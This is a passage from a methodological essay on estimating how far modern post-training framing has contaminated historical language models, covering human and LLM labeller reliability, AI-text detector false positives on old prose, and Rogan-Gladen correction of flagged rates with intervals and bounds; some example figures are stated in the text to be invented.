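Suppose the tester labels an answer trained framing if its probability of being so is at least 80 per cent, period balance if it is below 20 per cent, and "cannot tell" otherwise. The second answer is then labelled "cannot tell" without the phrase and trained framing with it. A ratio can also be below 1. In the first answer, waiting for a commission might be one-twentieth as common among trained answers as among period ones with the same two signs. That would reduce the odds of trained framing from 2.57 to 0.13 and the probability to 11 per cent.

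Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs occur independently of one another among the trained answers and among the period answers.

| Sign | Trained answers | Period answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld verdict | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Unnamed camps | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Both, if independent | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Both, as counted | 48 | 16 | 3 |

Like the features of attribution, these two signs tend to occur together, so the second adds less than it seems to. With the counted ratio of 3, the probability is 56 per cent instead of 72. The phrase may also overlap with the other two signs. If it is only three times as common among answers that already have both, the final probability is 79 per cent instead of 95, and the label goes back to "cannot tell".

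There is some reason to expect this overlap in text influenced by Claude. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess which company's model wrote a text and to explain the guess. For news articles by Claude, one model often pointed to a balanced, non-partisan stance, and another to sources that were unnamed or identified only by role. The paper doesn't report how often both features appeared in the same article, so a tester would have to count how often they occur together. If there are too few examples to count, it is safer to use only the strongest sign.

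### How well experts recognise prose from 1914

People find it hard to judge a single passage. For a 2025 study of anachronism, Underwood and colleagues selected 250 passages from books of 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about beri-beri, which writers then often explained as a fungal disease. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and collected answers from GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and versions of GPT-4o-mini tuned on other passages in the set.

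Three experts each read 120 answers and decided whether each was plausible for a writer in 1914. After a practice round, they agreed 79.4 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement was due to chance, because they called answers plausible twice as often as not. Cohen's kappa corrects for that, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.554, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 54 per cent of the time:

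(0.794 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.554

The experts often had to look up facts, and they had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric an answer should be to suit 1914. They accepted 48 per cent of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, 64 per cent from GPT-4o and 80 per cent from the tuned versions. They did not judge the authentic passages in the same way, so it is unclear how close 80 per cent is to the score those passages would have received.

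The researchers then gave new experts four unlabelled answers to each question, three from models and one from the period, and asked them to pick the authentic one. The experts were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They picked a tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent.

The researchers' dating program was easier to fool, since it could hardly distinguish a tuned model's prose from the originals. When such a program dates a text to the right period, that is weak evidence that a reader would find nothing modern in it.

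Up to 20 per cent of the prompted answers, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". These disclaimers did not lower the plausibility scores, so the models' scores are probably too high. A tester who uses modern answers to check labellers should remove the disclaimers first, or the labellers will recognise the answers as modern without considering how they treat the two sides.

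The two tests used different questions, so the 79.4 and 56 per cent are not directly comparable. But the second test included an authentic passage in every set, which showed how often experts recognised authentic prose. *TimeCapsule* shows why this check is needed. Two scholars of English judged 20 paragraphs one at a time, half of them genuine Victorian prose. In 45 per cent of their judgments on the genuine paragraphs, they said a machine had written them. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" dated from the 1990s, and accepted a machine's paragraph on parish life as authentic because it was boring. The two scholars also agreed only weakly with each other (kappa 0.271). Two readers and 20 paragraphs are too few for a reliable rate, but the mistakes show that experts can mistake period prose for a modern imitation.

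Readers still disagree when they compare answers side by side. For their later Chronologic test, Underwood and colleagues had six readers pick the better answer in each of 90 pairs of model answers. Two readers saw each pair, and they agreed 66.7 per cent of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included many close pairs.

To label balance, the tester can show each answer beside a period reply and a modern assistant's reply to the same question. The labeller then picks the reply that treats opposing views more like the answer does, or marks "cannot tell" if the two are equally close. The labeller doesn't have to remember how people argued in 1914, but the result depends on which two replies the tester chose.

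### Modern and historical models as judges

Automatic judges are cheaper than experts, but a modern judge may overlook modern habits that it shares. If it was trained to survey both sides, it might treat a survey as the normal way to answer and look for modern influence only in the vocabulary. Judges can also favour familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a model's preference for its own answers may be part of a wider preference for text it finds predictable.

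A judge can also favour models tuned on its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then tuned smaller models on each set of answers and used the three large models as judges. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged Mistral models tuned on their answers, the win rate each gave the model tuned on its own answers was on average 23.6 per cent above the mean of the two judges' rates for that model. For GPT-4o and Llama the figure was about zero. The bias tended to be greatest with the smallest tuned models and on subjective questions.

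Claude models should therefore not be the only judges of talkie, since they judged its answers and conversed with it during post-training. The comparison is closer for GPT-1900, which learned from answers that modern models wrote. In both cases the tester wants a label rather than a preference, so the bias could be much larger or smaller.

Adding judges from other companies may not help if they all make the same mistake. In their study of temperature in old German texts, Creanga and Dinu found that six models from six companies were all biased in the same direction, so a majority vote would have kept the bias.

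Still, modern judges can do some of this work well. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who supplied its ideas, including its claims and organisation. This distinction is useful for historical models, whose wording may be old even when the arrangement is modern. The hardest texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 98 per cent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon in 30 per cent. These were modern stories, not arguments about hanging, but the range shows that a tester can't assume one strong model will judge as well as another.

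Underwood and colleagues also measured the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it compared answers with authentic ones. It failed to reject wrong answers 2.7 per cent of the time and rejected valid ones 4.2 per cent of the time. Before measuring these errors, however, they had moved the questions it often misjudged to a different scoring method. These included all the questions that asked for a passage suited to a particular social context, and judging those answers is closer to judging balance. The researchers also say they would need to validate another judge before testing Anthropic's own models.

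A historical base model would have no modern post-training to bias it, but it may be too weak to judge. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test where guessing would score about 25 per cent, Luo and colleagues report 27.9 per cent for TypewriterLM's base model and 35.6 per cent for talkie's. Period training alone doesn't make a model a good judge. Creanga and Dinu fine-tuned a small model, pretrained only on historical German, to rate temperatures, and its ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (−0.016), while a simple method based on word counts reached 0.32. A historical base model is more useful for measuring how probable a passage is, as in the comparison with its modern twin, because that doesn't require following a labelling guide.

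If a tester does use a modern judge, a few precautions are worth taking.

- Ask about the arrangement of the argument separately from the wording.
- Have the judge quote its evidence before choosing a label. Asking for explanations raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on ideas by more than 10 points for human ideas in AI prose, as Desai and colleagues found.
- Remove dates from the answers. When Opus 5.5 argued from a date that an AI-written text with human ideas was too old for AI, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3 to 35.4 per cent.
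- In a side-by-side comparison, run each pair in both orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position.

### AI-text detectors on old documents

Commercial AI-text detectors test whether a machine wrote a text rather than whether its framing is modern. A flawless detector would therefore flag every answer from talkie, including any that follows Askew perfectly.

Underwood and colleagues trained one program to date text and another to distinguish authentic period prose from model imitations. On scales where 100 is the ideal, the conversational version of talkie scored 87.7 for date but only 32.1 for human authenticity. The base version scored 32.6 for authenticity, so the modern judge doesn't explain the low score. The researchers advise against giving the authenticity score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it.

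Detectors also flag some genuine old documents as AI-written. Originality, which sells a detector, says in *Most Common Reasons for False Positives With Originality* that public-domain works can trigger false alarms because it trained the detector on modern writing. Its examples include the King James Bible and the American Constitution, although the parts of *Romeo and Juliet* and Sherlock Holmes that it tried were rated fully human. Short texts can also be misjudged. A 50-word introduction by one of Originality's own staff received an AI score of 79 per cent, so the detector would be poorly suited to a Victorian editor's two-line reply.

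Detectors may misclassify the US Constitution for the opposite reason. In an Ars Technica article copied by the AI Incident Database, Edward Tian, creator of the detector GPTZero, explains that the text appears so often in training data that models can predict it easily. Some detectors treat predictable text as machine-written. Dallas Express reports that the news site Decrypt tried four detectors on part of the Declaration of Independence, and only two classified it as fully human. Repeated exposure in training would not explain a false alarm on an obscure correspondence column, but the column's unfamiliar style might.

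Automatic detectors can misjudge even mid-twentieth-century prose. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) tested detectors on the passage in which Alan Turing asks "Can machines think?" and on several versions that language models had reworked. The detectors often rated the reworked versions as less machine-like than Turing's original.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) found that false-positive rates on human academic texts from 2018 to 2022 ranged from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the detector. The newest systems do much better on English. Desai and colleagues found that the detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Those documents came from sources such as student essays, news and web text, so the result may not hold for magazines of the 1880s.

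Adjusting a detector for unfamiliar prose can also make it useless. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages as machine-written. With thresholds reset to flag only 1 per cent of the human passages in a calibration set, none of these detectors caught more than 1.3 per cent of the machine-written passages. A tester who adjusts a detector to stop it flagging Victorian prose should also check how much it still catches.

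### Testing labellers on texts of known origin

People and automatic judges should take the same test before they label a historical model's answers. The test needs authentic period passages, which they should not label as trained framing, and answers known to be modern, which they should. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that, without a separate standard of quality, a judge's high score for its own answer could reflect either bias or a better answer. In this test, the known origin of each text provides that standard.

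Some of the modern answers should use period vocabulary, since those in modern wording would be too easy to identify. The tester can ask an assistant to answer in the words of 1900, then keep the answers that still have the modern form. All the texts should be similar in length, free of dates and scanning errors, and in random order. Whoever writes the guide may revise it after a practice set, but the final test should use new texts and questions.

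The period passages should come from several genres in known proportions. These results are invented.

| Texts of known origin | Number | Labelled trained framing | Labelled "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to correspondents | 50 | 2 (4%) | 6 |
| Judges' summings-up | 50 | 7 (14%) | 15 |
| Pro and con digests | 50 | 15 (30%) | 12 |
| Modern answers in period words | 150 | 102 (68%) | 30 |

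The labellers wrongly flagged 24 of the 150 period passages, or 16 per cent, but that average describes none of the genres well. If the historical model mostly writes short replies, the 4 per cent rate for short replies is more relevant, though it is based on only 50 replies and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent. These shares provide the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct an estimate of contamination.

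The high rate for digests would suggest that labellers were treating any text without a verdict as modern. The tester could add more of Askew's entries to the reference set, revise the guide, and then test the revised guide on digests the labellers had not seen.

Answers from a historical base model make a useful extra group, because a machine wrote them but no modern judge shaped them. If labellers flag 5 per cent of the authentic replies and 40 per cent of the base model's answers to the same questions, they may be reacting to repetition or muddled sentences, which are signs of machine writing rather than modern framing. Leaked modern text could also explain some of the difference, so the tester should read the flagged answers and check which signs the labellers recorded.

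## How labelling errors distort the contamination estimate

Testing labellers on texts of known origin shows roughly how often they make mistakes, so the tester can correct their count. If they flag 60 of a historical model's 200 answers as trained framing, the uncorrected estimate of the contamination rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could be 23 per cent, 56 per cent or zero, depending on the labellers' error rates. These numbers are invented, as are all those below that don't come from a named study.

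### From flags to a contamination rate

Labellers flag some contaminated answers correctly and some uncontaminated answers by mistake. Adding the two gives

flagged share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

- **p** is the true contamination rate, so 1 − p is the share of answers that are uncontaminated.
- **Se** is the sensitivity, the share of contaminated answers that the labellers flag.
- **Sp** is the specificity, the share of uncontaminated answers that they leave unflagged, so 1 − Sp is the rate of false alarms.

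Multiplying out the right-hand side gives p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 leaves p on its own:

p = (flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen derived it for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They warned that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction when a language model does the judging.

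If the labellers have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, the 60 flags give

p = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 = 23%

The table compares this with two other pairs of error rates. It rounds the counts, so they may not add up exactly.

| Se | Sp | Contaminated answers flagged | Contaminated answers missed | False alarms | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
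| 0.80 | 0.85 | 37 | 9 | 23 | 23% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 56 | 56 | 4 | 56% |

With a specificity of 0.70, labellers would flag 30 per cent of uncontaminated answers, perhaps because they mistake period debate forms, such as Askew's columns, for modern hedging. If all 200 answers were uncontaminated, that rate would produce 60 flags, so false alarms could account for every flag.

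If sensitivity is 0.50, half the contaminated answers pass as period writing because they hedge in good period style. Few of the 60 flagged answers are false alarms, but nearly 60 other contaminated answers go unnoticed. The dating program that Underwood and colleagues used in 2025 also missed modern text. It dated prose from the tuned GPT-4o-mini slightly more like authentic passages than it did prose from GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

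Lee and colleagues show that labelling errors cancel only when the true contamination rate equals (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For a sensitivity (Se) of 0.80 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.85, that rate is 43 per cent. The uncorrected flagged share is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above.

False alarms matter most when contamination is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found for violations of online content rules. If only 2 per cent of answers are contaminated, labellers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. If they caught every contaminated answer but raised just as many false alarms, they would flag 6.9 per cent.

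### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of texts, so both are uncertain. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty:

variance of p = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here F is the flagged share, n is the number of answers from the model, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of period and modern texts, respectively, in the labellers' test. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

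| What the tester knows about the error rates | Interval around 23% |
|---|---|
| Both exactly | 13 to 33% |
| Estimates from 100 period and 100 modern texts | 10 to 36% |
| Estimates from 20 period and 20 modern texts | 1 to 45% |

With 100 texts of each kind, the interval is 0 to 22 per cent for the estimate of 0 per cent, and 36 to 75 per cent for the estimate of 56 per cent. A corrected rate of zero therefore doesn't show that a model is free of contamination.

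A medical example shows how a small validation sample can make a corrected rate uncertain. Edwards and colleagues analysed 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 of whom (5.3 per cent) had a positive rapid test for HIV. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 lowered the rate to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

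The simple interval can be unreliable in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* says that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues adjust the counts slightly before calculating the interval, so 10 to 36 per cent becomes 9 to 36 per cent. They also simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For all but a few true values, intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

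They also give a rule for dividing a limited number of test texts between period and modern ones. For the 23 per cent case, they recommend about two period texts for each modern one, because most of the answers are probably uncontaminated and false alarms among them add more uncertainty. With 200 test texts in all, this split narrows the margin by only about half a point, so having enough texts matters more than dividing them perfectly.

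The uncertainty estimate also needs to account for repeated answers to the same question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs taken from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. Pairs from one paper have a lot in common, so the researchers resampled whole papers with replacement 10,000 times. Each time, they also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity and recalculated the rate. A tester of historical models can resample whole questions in the same way, keeping each question's answers together.

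### When two equally contaminated models seem to differ

One pair of error rates may not suit every model. In the invented test of labellers described earlier, sensitivity was 0.68, but specificity was 0.96 for replies to correspondents and 0.70 for pro and con digests. Suppose one model writes only replies to correspondents, another writes only pro and con digests, and exactly 20 per cent of each model's answers are contaminated.

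| | Short replies | Columns of pros and cons |
|---|---|---|
| True contamination rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged share | 17% | 38% |
| Corrected with an average specificity of 0.84 | 2% | 42% |
| Corrected with each form's own specificity | 20% | 20% |

The labellers wrongly flag the columns more often, so the second model looks more than twice as contaminated as the first. Correcting with the average specificity makes the comparison worse, because the formula divides the 21-point gap by 0.68 + 0.84 − 1, or 0.52, which nearly doubles it. Recovering the true rates requires using the separate error rates.

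Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of contaminated texts in the test differs from the proportion in the model's answers, so a tester can use equal numbers of modern and period texts. But this assumes that the labellers' error rates are the same on the test texts as on the model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the rates differ between models.

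Fiedler had language models, including Mistral Large, judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a standard test. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One pair of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
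| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using shared error rates moved the estimate further from the truth, and the interval still excluded the true value. Using separate rates avoided that, but the judge assessed Gemma's answers so poorly that the interval was too wide to be useful.

A method called PPI++ did better. It averages a small set of true labels for a model's own answers, then adjusts that average using the judge's labels on a larger set. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. The method is hard to use on a historical model because it needs true labels, and nobody can be sure whether post-training shaped a particular answer.

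A base model's answers are a partial substitute. They cannot be contaminated in this sense, since the model has had no post-training, so the share that labellers leave unflagged gives a specificity for that model. That figure applies to the finished model only if the two versions write in similar forms. Finding the sensitivity for each model is harder, because even a model deliberately trained on modern answers would probably give some answers in a period form.

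Error rates can also differ by topic and decade. Labellers who can compare many period replies about capital punishment may recognise older ways of arguing about it more reliably than they would for a question with few replies. They may also know the prose of 1900 better than that of 1830. The length of a reply can matter even more. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, the detector Fakespot wrongly flagged 25.5 per cent of human-written Kazakh passages as machine-written overall, but 87.6 per cent of 50-word excerpts. Labellers judge framing rather than machine authorship, but they could have a similar problem with short replies.

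*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) warns that labelling models differ in the mistakes they make, so the choice of model can change a study's result. If a developer tests one version of a historical model with Claude and the next with Gemini, a fall in the flagged share could come from the change of labelling model.

### Correcting within groups

The remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for groups of similar texts, correct each group, and then average the results according to each group's share of the model's answers. Lee and colleagues suggest this for short and long responses. Here it is applied to another model with 60 flags in 200 answers:

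| Form of answer | Answers | Flagged | Se | Sp | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 150 | 36 (24%) | 0.68 | 0.96 | 31% |
| Columns of pros and cons | 50 | 24 (48%) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 47% |
| All answers | 200 | 60 (30%) | | | 35% |

Applying the average specificity of 0.84 to every answer would give an estimate of only 27 per cent, because most of this model's answers are short replies, which produce few false alarms.

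Smaller groups make the estimates less certain. If the error rates for the columns come from 50 digests and 150 modern texts, the interval around 47 per cent runs from 6 to 89. The tester should therefore use only a few groups, chosen before seeing the results, and collect more test texts for the ones that matter most. The table also assumes equal sensitivity for both forms. The tester should check this separately, using modern answers written in each form.

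*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to limit the uncertainty. The method estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that are plausible given a small set of human labels. If labellers flagged 80 of 100 contaminated texts, for example, it would keep the sensitivity between about 0.75 and 0.84. Doing this within groups reduced the average squared error by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative tested. The method introduces some bias to reduce random variation, and the reliability of its ranges depends on the quality of the human labels.

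### Impossible values and bounds

The formula sometimes gives a rate below 0 or above 100 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.65, the 60 flags give −11 per cent, because labellers with that specificity would flag about 35 per cent of the answers even if none was contaminated. With a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.95, the same flags give 125 per cent. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, explains that such results are inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

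The estimated contamination rate lies between 0 and 100 per cent only if the flagged share is between 1 − Sp and Se. A share slightly outside this range may be due to chance. In 200 answers, for instance, chance could explain a flagged share of 30 per cent when the lower limit is 35. A share far outside the range suggests that the texts used to test the labellers were too different from the model's answers. Replacing a negative estimate with zero is common, but the report should also give the original value, since it may be the only sign of this mismatch.

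The "cannot tell" labels provide another check. In the invented test, counting them as unflagged gives a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.84, while counting them as flagged gives 0.88 and 0.62. If the labellers flag 60 of a model's answers and mark another 40 "cannot tell", the two methods give similar corrected rates of 27 and 24 per cent. If the methods instead gave 27 and 60 per cent, the labellers would probably be using "cannot tell" differently on the model's answers than on the test texts.

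Some results cannot be corrected. If Se + Sp equals 1, the labellers flag contaminated and uncontaminated answers equally often, and the formula divides by zero. A judge that flags nothing is also uninformative unless its sensitivity is known to be high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge of customer-service-style agents that caught only about a fifth of error patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch, so no correction could recover the true rate. A modern judge that classifies both-sides framing as normal could fail in the same way.

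When the tester can give only ranges for the error rates, the contamination estimate should also be a range. If the sensitivity is between 0.50 and 0.80 and the specificity between 0.70 and 0.95, 60 flags in 200 answers are compatible with any contamination rate from 0 to 56 per cent. Raising the lowest plausible specificity to 0.85 would raise the lower bound to 23 per cent and leave the upper bound unchanged. Allowing for chance variation in the 200 answers would widen these bounds.

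Bounds on the contamination rate can still answer some questions. For example, an upper bound of 40 per cent is enough for a historian who needs to know only whether most of a model's answers are contaminated. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used limits on the accuracy of early COVID-19 tests, and on how people were selected for testing, to rule out a fatality rate as low as that of flu.

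Bounds are also appropriate when experts' opinions stand in for known origins, because experts make mistakes too. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that in this case the possible values of sensitivity and specificity depend on each other. Treating every combination as possible makes the bounds wider than necessary.

### What happens if someone acts on the flags

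The correction estimates how many answers are contaminated but doesn't identify them. Suppose 120 of the model's 200 answers give both sides, including every flagged answer and every contaminated one. A historian who deletes the 60 flagged answers keeps 140, of which 60 (43 per cent) give both sides. The table shows the effect of this deletion under the three original pairs of error rates.

| Se and Sp | Authentic answers deleted | Contaminated answers kept | True share of uncontaminated answers giving both sides |
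|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.85 | 23 | 9 | 48% |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.50 and 0.95 | 4 | 56 | 10% |

With a specificity of 0.70, the historian discards 60 answers that follow period forms and makes the model's sources look more one-sided than they were. With a sensitivity of 0.50, nearly all of the 60 remaining two-sided answers are modern. The historian might cite them as evidence that people in 1913 were open-minded about hanging, and be more confident than before because the labellers had apparently removed the contamination.

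Keeping all the answers and correcting the totals is better. In the 23 per cent case, subtracting the estimated 46 contaminated answers leaves 154, of which 74, or 48 per cent, are two-sided. This works only if all the contaminated answers give both sides. Contaminated answers that give a flat modern verdict, for example on votes for women, would need a separate estimate.

A developer can do more lasting harm by using the flags to retrain the model. If the specificity is 0.70 and none of the answers is contaminated, training against the flagged answers would teach the model to avoid authentic forms such as Askew's columns. The labellers would then flag fewer answers, so the retraining would seem to have worked, but the model would be more dogmatic than its sources. To guard against this, the developer can compare the retrained model's rate of balanced answers with the period baseline and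 estimate the labellers' error rates again.

### A reporting checklist

The list below adapts Fiedler's advice on reporting model-judged evaluations for use with historical models. Its second item draws on the recommendation in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) to distinguish judging a model's output from labelling other text.

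1. Say whether the figure is the flagged share or a corrected contamination rate, and name the method of correction.
2. Name the people or models that labelled the texts, and say whether they labelled model answers, period passages or both. Note any judge that also helped to train the historical model.
3. Give the numbers of flagged, unflagged, one-sided and "cannot tell" answers, and explain how the calculation treats each.
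4. Describe the texts of known origin by number, genre, topic, decade and length.
5. Report sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, along with Se + Sp − 1. If that last figure is small, make a weaker claim.
6. Give a corrected rate for each group of answers and the weights used to combine them.
7. When comparing models, estimate error rates for each one, and report the difference in Se + Sp − 1 with its interval.
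8. Give an interval for the contamination rate that allows for the choice of answers, questions and test texts.
9. Report any impossible value before replacing it with 0 or 100 per cent, and give bounds where the error rates are only guesses.
10. Say whether anyone deleted the flagged answers or used them to retrain the model.
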